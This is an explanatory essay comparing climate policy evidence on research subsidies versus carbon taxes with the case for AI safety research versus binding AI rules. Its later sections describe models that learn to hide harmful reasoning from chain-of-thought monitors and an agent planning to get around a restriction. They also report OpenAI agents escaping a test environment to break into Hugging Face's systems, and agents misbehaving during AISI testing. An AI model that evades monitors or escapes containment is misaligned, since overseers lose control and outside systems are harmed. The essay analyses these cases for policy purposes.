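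Bush presented technology as his answer to climate change, so he linked research funding to the lack of emission limits more openly than British ministers have linked AI safety research to the lack of binding rules. The economist David Popp was cynical about such proposals, and wrote in *R&D Subsidies and Climate Policy* (2006) that research spending gives politicians "political cover" while they avoid the more painful costs of regulation. Jaffe and colleagues also offer a kinder explanation. If climate damage is modest now but will grow, a government might sensibly pay for research today and leave most of the emission cuts until later.

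Congress has never adopted a national limit on carbon dioxide. In 2009 the House passed a bill to create one, but the Senate did not vote on it. The technology programmes may have made it easier for Congress not to act, but coal states and senators worried about energy prices also opposed the bill, and would have done so even if the government had spent nothing on hydrogen.

### Two market failures

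A factory owner who pays nothing for polluting the air has no financial reason to pollute less, even though the pollution harms other people. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. A government can correct it by charging for the pollution or limiting it.

Jaffe and colleagues explain that inventors have the opposite problem, because they earn less than their inventions are worth to society. A company that develops a cheaper way to clean its exhaust pays for all the research, but rivals can learn from the result. Patents protect the invention only partly, and competition forces the company to share some of the value with its customers through lower prices. Popp cites estimates that an extra dollar of research typically returns 30% to 50% a year to society but only 7% to 15% to the company. At those rates, companies will turn down a lot of worthwhile research. Governments can correct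 this by funding some of that research.

The market supplies too little clean technology because of both problems, and correcting one does not correct the other. A charge on pollution makes a cleaner process more valuable, but its inventor still captures only part of that value. A research subsidy leads to more inventions but gives polluters no reason to use them. If a filter costs $1 million a year to run and public research cuts that to $500,000, a factory that can pollute for free still saves $500,000 a year by not running it.

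Research alone can solve the problem if it makes the clean technology cheaper than the dirty one, as Bush hoped it would with hydrogen cars. It can't do this for an add-on such as carbon capture, which costs money to run and gives the plant's owner nothing to sell unless someone will buy the carbon dioxide.

Jaffe and colleagues still see a case for funding research when a government won't limit emissions, because research may be one of the few tools available. It is worth funding if its benefits exceed its costs. A government can also commit money to research now, whereas companies may not believe its promise to impose a high carbon price in fifteen years. But Jaffe and colleagues warn that substituting technology policy for environmental policy can be costly.

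The government's record as a funder is mixed. Jaffe and colleagues cite work that found enormous waste in the breeder reactor and synthetic fuel programmes of the 1970s, but significant benefits from solar cell research that decade. A review of two decades of federal research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels found that a few successes justified the cost of the rest. The successful programmes tended to involve many companies rather than a single contractor.

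### A research subsidy and a carbon tax compared

Popp put both market failures into a model of the world economy that runs for 350 years. In the model, people produce goods with capital, labour and energy, and the energy comes from fossil fuels or a carbon-free source. Burning fossil fuels warms the planet, which reduces output. Research can make energy use more efficient or make the carbon-free source cheaper. The price of the carbon-free source at time *t* is

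$$p_t = \frac{P_0}{H_t^{\eta}}$$

where $P_0$ is its starting price, $H_t$ is the accumulated knowledge about it, and $\eta$ sets how strongly knowledge lowers the price. In Popp's main case, doubling the knowledge cuts the price by 24%.

He then compared three policies, the best possible carbon tax, the best possible research subsidy and a combination of the two, against a world with neither. He measured the gain from each as the present value of the extra consumption over the whole period.

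| Policy | Gain (trillions of 1990 dollars) | Share of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax and research subsidy | 2.43 | 100% |
| Carbon tax alone | 2.31 | 95% |
| Research subsidy alone, counting the climate benefits of research | 0.27 | 11% |
| Research subsidy alone, correcting only for copying | 0.23 | 9% |

By 2105, a subsidy that corrects for copying, used alone, raises spending on carbon-free energy research by 50%, while the tax alone raises it by only 5%. Yet emissions fall by 15% under the tax and hardly change under the subsidy, because the subsidy gives energy users no new reason to switch to carbon-free energy.

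The result depends partly on Popp's assumptions that half of any new energy research would displace other research, and that a dollar of that other research is worth as much to society as four dollars of ordinary investment. When he assumes instead that new energy research displaces nothing, the subsidy alone produces a larger gain than the tax alone. Most of the extra gain is in economic output, however, and the climate is little better off.

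The tax is also small, starting at $10.30 per ton of carbon (about $2.80 per ton of carbon dioxide), because the model puts a low value on climate damage. Someone who expects worse damage would want much deeper cuts than those behind the 95% figure. Popp tested a stricter policy that held emissions at their 1995 level. Adding a research subsidy made that policy slightly cheaper but did not lower temperatures further.

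### Six ways to make the same cut

Popp compared policies by their total benefit, so a weak policy could score badly only because it cut emissions less. Fischer and Newell (2008), in *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, avoided this problem by setting each of six policies at the level that would cut total carbon dioxide emissions by 4.8%, and then comparing their costs. They modelled the American electricity industry over a five-year stage, in which companies can invest in research, and a twenty-year stage, in which they can use what they learned.

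| Policy | Level needed | Annual cost | Cost relative to an emissions price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on emissions | $7 per ton of carbon dioxide | $0.24 billion | 1.00 |
| Limit on average emissions per unit of electricity, with tradable permits | 765, then 743 tons per gigawatt-hour | $0.33 billion | 1.41 |
| Tax on electricity from fossil fuels | 0.83 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.38 billion | 1.61 |
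| Minimum share of renewable electricity | 6.0%, then 9.6% | $0.48 billion | 2.04 |
| Subsidy for producing renewable electricity | 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.58 billion | 2.47 |
| Subsidy for renewable energy research | 88% of research costs | $2.9 billion | 12.49 |

The research subsidy is so expensive because it cuts emissions by only 0.4% in the first five years, while fossil fuel plants run much as before. Nearly all of the cut has to come later, when renewable energy has become cheap enough to displace fossil fuels on price alone. Making it that cheap takes more than forty times the usual amount of research. Under an emissions price, power companies immediately burn less coal and more gas, customers use slightly less electricity, and renewable energy needs to improve much less.

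Fischer and Newell repeated the comparison with different assumptions about demand, the productivity of research and how easily companies can copy one another. The research subsidy cost between 3.5 and 44 times as much as the emissions price and ranked last every time. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the figure of 12.49.

The best policy combined an emissions price with a 50% research subsidy and a small payment for producing renewable electricity. Adding the subsidy and the payment lowered the emissions price needed for the same cut from $7 to $4.50, and the economy gained about $40 million a year instead of bearing a cost. Most of the emission cuts still came from the price. Without it, the 50% research subsidy would have cut emissions by only 1.4%.

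Defenders of a research-first policy can fairly reply that the model covers only modest cuts through gradual improvements in existing technology. Fischer and Newell partly accept this, saying that research probably matters more if the goal is deep cuts through breakthroughs, which they did not study. Solar power has since become cheaper than power from new fossil fuel plants in many places. Public research contributed to that, but so did years of subsidies and purchase requirements that gave manufacturers a large market.

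### Sulphur dioxide scrubbers

Both models assume that companies respond to incentives in a particular way. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) studied how inventors actually responded in an older case, the control of sulphur dioxide from American power plants. Sulphur dioxide irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes it by putting the exhaust gas in contact with a substance such as limestone.

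Congress also started with research on air pollution, authorising federal money for it in 1955 and leaving control to the states. In 1963 it expanded the research and gave the federal government only limited enforcement powers. Before 1970, inventors filed no more than four relevant patents a year. Congress ordered national air quality standards that year, and from then on inventors filed at least 76 a year. The number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

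Some of the increase began slightly earlier, in 1967, when Congress considered national standards but didn't adopt them. Patenting peaked again in 1988, while Congress was debating a tougher law that it failed to pass. Experts told the researchers that inventors had been preparing for that law. A credible prospect of regulation can apparently prompt some of the invention that a rule would, at least for a while.

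Taylor and colleagues also compared the patent counts with laws and with public research spending. In their longest series, legal events explained 39% of the variation in patenting and research spending explained 4%. The comparison slightly favors regulation, because the researchers had to judge how long inventors would keep responding to each law but used the spending figures unadjusted. Patent counts also leave out research that scientists publish without patenting. But the jump in patenting after 1970 is too large for either problem to explain.

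Public research was still important. In 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for three prototype scrubbers at a power plant run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Taylor and colleagues call this facility key to the scrubbers now used around the world. The EPA's 1971 standard for new plants had to be based on adequately demonstrated technology, and power companies were suing, arguing that scrubbers didn't qualify. The agency increased its research in the mid-1970s to prove that they worked. The research therefore helped protect the rule that gave companies a reason to buy the resulting technology.

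Companies also learned by using the equipment. *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants* (2005), a companion paper by the same three researchers, reports that operating costs fell predictably as more plants installed scrubbers.

The design of a rule affects what people invent. Before 1990, regulators required many new plants to install scrubbers, and owners gained little by removing more pollution than required. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, another study by Popp, found that inventors in this period made scrubbers cheaper to run but not noticeably better at removing sulphur. After Congress introduced tradable pollution permits in 1990, a plant that removed more sulphur could sell its spare permits, and newly patented scrubbers removed more of it. Many plants met the new limits without scrubbers by switching to coal with less sulphur.

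### Does a mild policy lower support for a strong one?

A weak policy can do harm if it makes people less willing to accept a strong one. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this with a carbon tax and a "nudge", which slightly changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. Their nudge enrolled households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

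In 2017, the economist Richard Thaler, who helped to popularise nudges, remarked that critics who accused people of using nudges in place of stronger policies could cite only an opinion article, which Loewenstein had co-written. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* recounts that Hagmann and Ho read the remark over lunch and thought an experiment could settle the question.

The researchers ran six studies, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants who could also choose the nudge supported the carbon tax less than those who considered the tax alone. Mother Jones' *Support for climate change policies is a mile wide and an inch deep* (2019) quotes the researchers as explaining that people want a solution without large costs and may exaggerate what a cheap one can do. Participants generally thought the nudge would cut pollution at least as well as the tax, but the nudge also reduced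 support for the tax among people who knew that the tax worked better.

According to Carnegie Mellon University, the nudge no longer lowered support for the carbon tax when researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve, or when they instead explained that the government could use the tax revenue to reduce other taxes. Participants who learned how small the nudge's effect was still liked it just as much.

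These experiments are the most direct evidence that offering a mild policy can reduce support for a strong one. However, they measured what people said about proposals, and legislatures also respond to lobbyists, donors and party leaders. The experiments also tested a nudge rather than a research programme. The researchers could tell participants roughly how much the nudge would achieve, but nobody can say in advance what a research programme will discover, so exaggerated hopes for research are harder to correct.

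### Carbon and frontier AI compared

None of these researchers was writing about AI, and applying their results to it means allowing for some large differences, the biggest of which is measurement. A ton of carbon dioxide is the same wherever it comes from, and a power company can calculate its emissions from the fuel it burns, so a government can put a price on each ton and let companies find the cheapest way to cut. Fischer and Newell could compare six policies fairly only because they could hold the emissions cut at 4.8% for all of them.

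The risk from frontier AI has no unit of measurement comparable to the ton of carbon dioxide. Testers can count how often an agent breaks its instructions in a particular exercise, but they can't reliably convert the count into a probability of catastrophe. A government could tax computing power instead, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. It would have to rely mostly on duties to test, report and take precautions, which the economic models do not cover. Figures such as 95% and 12.49 therefore can't be used to compare the value of an AI law with that of an alignment fund.

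Research is more valuable for AI than it was for carbon because AI lacks a good measure, and regulators need research to know what to require. The scrubber case is closer to AI, since the EPA had to show that the technology worked before its standard could withstand a legal challenge. But officials could still measure the sulphur leaving a chimney to tell whether a plant had complied.

Private incentives differ too. A power company with no emission limit gains nothing from installing a scrubber, whereas an AI developer can charge more for a more reliable model, so it may adopt some safety research without a rule.

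## Whether safety research can do the work of a rule

Safety research that improves a product can achieve part of what a rule would. How much it can achieve depends on how widely developers use the results without being legally required to, and on whether paying for research makes a rule less likely.

### An illustrative model

Suppose that frontier AI would cause $H$ units of harm if nobody took precautions. Researchers have developed a safeguard that prevents a share $e$ of the harm wherever developers use it, and developers use it for a share $a$ of their risky work. Then

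$$\text{harm avoided} = H \times a \times e$$

Research raises $e$ by making the safeguard work better, while a rule raises $a$ by making more developers use it. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Policy | $a$ | $e$ | Harm avoided, if $H$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Research doubles $e$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 24 |
| A rule raises $a$ | 0.9 | 0.3 | 27 |
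| Both | 0.9 | 0.6 | 54 |

Research alone adds 12 units and the rule alone adds 15, but together they add 42, because research improves the safeguard that the rule spreads. The climate economists likewise found that research funding worked well alongside a limit on emissions.

Now suppose the rule has only a 50% chance of passing. Without new research, the expected harm avoided is halfway between 12 and 27, or 19.5. If the government funds research, and this changes the chance of a rule to $q$, the expected harm avoided is

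$$100 \times e \times (0.4 + 0.5q)$$

If the research raises $e$ only to 0.4, the harm avoided comes to $16 + 20q$ units. This is less than 19.5 when $q$ is below 17.5%, which leaves people worse off than if the government had never funded the research. If the research raises $e$ to 0.6, they avoid at least 24 units of harm and are better off even if the rule never passes. Without the rule, they break even when $e$ is about 0.49.

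The original chance of a rule matters as much as the quality of the research. If a rule had less than about a 27% chance to begin with, even the small improvement to 0.4 is worth having, whatever the research does to $q$. A minister who expects Washington to block a bill can therefore reasonably fund research and accept the political risk. If the research makes a rule more likely, as a precursor would, even the small improvement is well worth having. With $q$ at 70%, people avoid 30 units of harm.

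There is some reason to expect $q$ to fall. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, which favours self-regulation, quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor as writing that when industries regulate themselves effectively, "the threat of external regulation correspondingly diminishes", and that companies regulate themselves partly for that reason. Gavoor was writing about companies' own schemes, but a public institute that tests models with companies' consent could have a similar effect, since in the nudge experiments a mild policy could reduce support for a strong one. None of this gives a figure for $q$, and a fall from 50% to below 17.5% would be large.

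### The safety tax

The model treats $a$ as fixed unless a law changes it, which is too pessimistic for some safeguards. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. The tax is small or nonexistent if customers buy only safe products. The paper's example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy if it drove well but often crashed.

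A language model that follows instructions is easier to sell than one that doesn't, so companies adopt safety research on following instructions without a rule requiring it. Customers have less reason to pay for precautions that protect somebody else. For example, a stronger barrier around an internal test mainly protects strangers whose computers the AI agent being tested might reach.

Jensen and his co-authors also model what happens when developers compete. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

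$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here $p$ is the system's performance, $s$ is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts of computing power used for each. $A$ and $B$ set how productive that computing power is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly its benefits grow as more is used. $\theta$ represents the safety tax by setting how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of the total performance, and a disaster hurts every developer.

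When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and $\theta$ is 1.5, a developer that doubles its spending on both safety and performance multiplies $s$, the odds of avoiding a disaster, by $2^{0.5-0.75}$, or about 0.84, so they fall by 16%. If $\theta$ is 0.5 instead, the odds rise by 19%.

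A moderate discount for one developer can also reduce safety. A very large discount increases it, because rivals can no longer compete, which leaves the leader free to be careful. Jensen and colleagues point out that this may not hold if developers want advanced AI sooner for its own sake. They tested their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers but did not prove them in general.

These results count against treating cheap computing for AI companies as a safety policy, but not against AISI's credits for outside researchers, because they concern the price developers pay for computing power.

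### When developers spend safety on speed

Developers may also respond to better safety research by taking more risks. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this problem. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a scenario in which a breakthrough lets every company align most of its systems cheaply. Several years later, the systems on the market are as risky as before, because each company has used the breakthrough to try to beat its rivals with more powerful systems.

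People may take more risks when something makes them safer, which economists call risk compensation. Drivers who wear seat belts may drive a little faster, but the belts still save lives. Competition between AI companies, however, can remove the whole benefit of safety research.

In the illustrative model, doubling the safeguard's effectiveness, $e$, without a rule reduces the remaining harm from 88 units to 76. If developers then build riskier systems, so that the underlying danger, $H$, rises by about 16%, from 100 to 116, the remaining harm returns to 88. A rule that limited the risk a company may take could prevent this, but a rule that only required companies to use the safeguard would not.

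Modeling Cooperation also describes a case where research helps without any rule. If a company has already pushed performance so far that going further would be prohibitively expensive, it can't turn extra safety into extra performance, so a safety improvement reduces risk. Oddly, this means research may help most with companies that care little about safety, since they are the ones already at that limit. For companies that take some care, only large improvements are sure to help.

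Safety research could even raise the total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely in practice. Neither model uses data on how AI companies have responded to real safety advances, so they show possible effects of competition but not how often those effects occur.

### Computing power for safety work

Safety research on frontier models needs a lot of computing power, most of which belongs to the developers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines what happens when a regulator makes a developer use more of its computing power for safety. His hypothetical company starts with 50% in research on more capable models, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Any increase for safety has to come from capability research or from serving customers.

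In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, $S$, and the danger at every later date is multiplied by $\exp(-S)$. Half of the learning continues without any dedicated computing power, for example because the company studies models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so the speed of learning at a safety share $s$ is

$$y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

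Nearly tripling the safety share, from 5% to 14.8%, speeds up learning by only 36%. But knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows, so Gan finds that the company should do more of its safety work near the start.

He considers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. If the chance of losing control of AI in that period is 75%, extra safety work, most of it done early, cuts it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. The extra work reduces service to customers, who lose 11.5% of the value they would otherwise have received.

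The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents his results as a conditional scenario, not as estimates of the real danger. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and says he checked all of its output.

Whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power depends on how many of the chips freed when the company finishes developing its most capable model can go to customers. If customers can use most of them, delaying completion deprives customers of a lot, and taking the computing power from them now does less harm. If they can't, a delay does little harm and capability research should contribute too. In Gan's main case, the dividing line is a customer share of 63.5% after completion.

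All these gains depend on a rule. Gan assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its chips and enforce the division, and that the company has no aims of its own. A public grant to a university pays for research but leaves the developer free to keep its own safety share at 5%.

Companies can also voluntarily raise the share of computing power they give to safety research. Gan notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over four years. According to Anthropic's figures for one week in 2026, safety research used about 6% of its research computing. A legal minimum would be hard to enforce because an inspector may be unable to tell safety research from capability research. Some work is both, and a company could meet its quota by relabelling projects.

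### The case for research first

A rule can raise $a$ and still do little good if it makes everybody use a poor safeguard. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. If a statute prescribes a test designed for one generation of chatbots, a developer may pass it and never look for the dangers of an agent that works unsupervised for days. They therefore expect regulation to become more specific as regulators learn more.

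Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues for trying practices out before requiring them. A voluntary trial can show lawmakers that a rule is workable. Early airlines, for example, adopted safety standards through their industry associations that later formed the basis of federal aviation rules.

A regulator also needs people who can do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concluded that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Cutting the testing budget under such a law would weaken the rule even if no one amended it.

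In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes a licensing system like the one for medicines. He argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency to handle, and that such an agency would hold too much power and attract pressure from both the industry and its opponents. He wants the government to fund specialised testing at CAISI, with private organisations checking companies' safety claims.

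But Ball also thinks that leaving AI alone is "unlikely to work", and he suggests turning California's and New York's transparency laws into a national standard. So he defends research and light rules as an alternative to licensing, but he doesn't defend relying on research alone.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, take a similar view of AI systems that automate AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that would be worth taking even if the danger turned out to be small. They don't want to slow the spread of existing AI, put careful companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. The areas where they recommend action include government expertise and technology for verifying what AI developers do.

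They nevertheless want Congress to pass legislation requiring incident reports, whistleblower protection, and transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated AI research. They would leave disclosure about the general science of AI voluntary. Their reason is that much of the best information about automated AI research is inside the companies, and progress could speed up with little warning.

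### The dispute over waiting for evidence

A government that acts before it understands a risk may adopt a useless or harmful rule, but people may be hurt while it waits for proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma".

One answer is to demand better evidence for stronger rules, as Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wrote that the risks behind a "highly committal" policy should meet a high evidentiary standard. They proposed that researchers classify the risks, study how much AI adds to each compared with existing technology, and then match policies to what they find.

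Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that an important class of rules should come before the research. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is process regulation. Uncertainty may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting duty sooner, because the reports help to resolve the uncertainty.

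"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would produce evidence about AI risks, including registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and documenting how to shut a system down. One of the 15 is a government institute that researches those risks. In February 2025, Britain, Canada and the United States each had such an institute but none of the other 14 measures in force. The EU had adopted all but one of the 15 at least in part.

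An institute can test the models it receives, but it can't easily learn what a company chooses not to disclose. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could not learn from the mistake.

Companies may avoid investigating risks. Lawyers commonly warn businesses against writing down dangers, because an opponent in court can use an engineer's email about a defect against them. Without a rule, the company that investigates a risk most carefully may create the most evidence against itself. A duty to document risks removes the advantage of not knowing, provided someone outside the company can examine the documents.

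The paper's most aggressive part concerns motives. Casper and his co-authors compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which funded research and publicised doubts to delay regulation. They also object that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company affiliations it did not list. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and had written in a personal capacity, but the article still did not name the companies.

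Undisclosed interests are a fair reason to read the article more carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. The article also called for incident reporting and for work on transparency requirements, but it didn't say what regulators should do about them. The two sides later moved closer. In their 2025 advice to California, Bommasani and colleagues recommended transparency and incident reports, both of which are process rules on Casper's list.

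Casper and his co-authors, however, are too quick to treat the burden of process rules as negligible. Registering a model may be just paperwork, but a thorough outside assessment takes time and gives the assessors access to valuable secrets. Casper and his co-authors answer that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. That supports regulating those developers more than it supports regulating a small company that has made no such promise. They also accept that the information collected under these rules could lead to stricter ones later, but reply that a democracy should be free to act on what it learns.

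A reporting duty produces little public knowledge if officials keep the reports to themselves. Publicly funded research can fail in the same way, as it did when CAISI stopped publishing.

In some older cases, the evidence existed long before the rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) points out that doctors had identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, by the middle of the nineteenth century, but federal officials did not begin to regulate the coal dust that causes it until 1969. More medical research in the meantime could have improved the diagnosis, but mine owners could have ignored the findings.

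### Self-regulation and the threat of a law

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that companies will adopt enough safeguards voluntarily. He argues in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself." In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the White House accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* argues that without enforceable standards that apply to everybody, some companies will cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to deal with the consequences.

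This argument applies even to honest companies. A developer may want to spend three more months testing a model and still release it early because a competitor is about to release its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, claims that over the past two years the three leading developers have all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. The group campaigns for regulation and has an interest in presenting the record this way, but Wheeler's argument does predict that companies will change voluntary commitments under competitive pressure.

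Nuclear power offers a more encouraging example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which their experts inspect one another's plants. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits the institute with making plants safer and more profitable. In his view, the institute works because it focuses on learning and leaves penalties to others. An engineer may describe a mistake more openly to a colleague than to an official who can fine the company.

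But he also writes that self-regulation generally works because companies fear a disaster and know that the government might impose something worse. He worries that the American government can no longer make that threat credibly. If he is right, Gavoor's observation is a problem for voluntary safety schemes, because the schemes reduce the pressure for a law, which gives companies less reason to keep them strict.

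One solution, which Lawfare recommends, is for an industry body to regulate AI companies under federal supervision. American financial regulators have used this model for nearly a century, and FINRA, for example, oversees stockbrokers this way. The government could then use the industry's expertise, which it lacks, and companies could not drop a standard just because they found it inconvenient.

AI companies already face some legal pressure. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues in *Slippery slop* that the laws on defective products, negligence and unfair business practices apply to them as to any other company. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its agents cause has a reason to contain them, even if no statute mentions AI. Khan still wants Congress to consider mandatory testing. Lawsuits work badly for a disaster so large that the company could never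 pay for it.

### What the funded techniques can do

The argument for research in place of a rule is strongest if a breakthrough is close. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic set the goal that interpretability would reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Such a tool would raise $e$ a great deal, because a developer could find a dangerous tendency before the model acted on it.

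The weaknesses that DARPA listed in its June 2026 guide suggest that the field still had a lot of progress to make. A developer can use an unreliable tool to find some of a model's problems, but can't safely conclude that the tool has found them all.

In his essay on interpretability, Amodei supported making companies disclose their safety practices, but he thought it was too early to mandate particular interpretability tests because nobody yet knew what a law should require. In Casper and his co-authors' terms, he wanted process regulation while the science matured. By mid-2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, he was calling for "more serious and binding regulation".

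A second technique is much simpler and available now. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer or act, and a person or another model can monitor this reasoning for signs of trouble. An agent that plans to get around a restriction may write the plan down first, which gives the monitor time to stop it.

A model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of what happens inside it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring this reasoning as a promising but fragile opportunity. If developers reward a model for harmless-looking reasoning during training, it may learn to leave out evidence of harmful behavior. Future models might also reason in a form that people can't read.

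Whether this technique survives therefore depends partly on choices that only developers can make. Public researchers can measure how much a monitor catches and show which training methods make reasoning less informative. But a developer that finds a faster training method may adopt it even if its monitors catch less. A rule might require the company to test for that loss and report it, without writing a particular technique into law.

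### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Ramos argues in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that the attack raises questions about who is accountable and how victims can get redress, and notes that other developers had seen agents escape. The attack shows fairly clearly what research and rules could each have contributed.

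More research might have given OpenAI a stronger test environment or a monitor that detected the escape as it happened. DARPA had asked for research on both only a month earlier, which suggests the existing tools were inadequate. Grants made that summer would have come too late, but an earlier programme could have helped if it had succeeded and OpenAI had used the results.

If the allegations in California's lawsuit are true, however, OpenAI already had better precautions and did not use them, so $a$ was too low. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has identified the same problem, which fits better with a low $e$. Both accounts could be partly true.

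A reporting duty alone would probably not have prevented the attack. Fist and colleagues note that the FRONTIER Act would require a developer's incident report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. But OpenAI could not report an escape it had not noticed. The June break-in at the Australian Medicare portal could have been a warning if the company had known about it in time.

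Reporting would have been more useful afterwards. For example, a reporting deadline would have shortened Australia's wait to hear about the Medicare breach. Officials who receive reports from several developers can also notice when the same weakness appears at more than one company and warn the others, which a grant-funded researcher without access to the reports could not do.

A law could require developers to keep test agents away from outside systems, watch them while they run and stop a test if they lose track of an agent. Such a containment duty would have applied before any harm occurred, so an inspector could have examined the test environment in advance. The inspector might also have missed a flaw, but OpenAI would have had to show that its monitoring worked before it ran the test.

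Lawmakers could begin with a general duty of this kind and let the technical standard develop as research improves. They would have to account for tests that need internet access to be realistic. AISI's agents also misbehaved when they had that access in July, so a containment duty would need to cover the government's testers as well as the companies.
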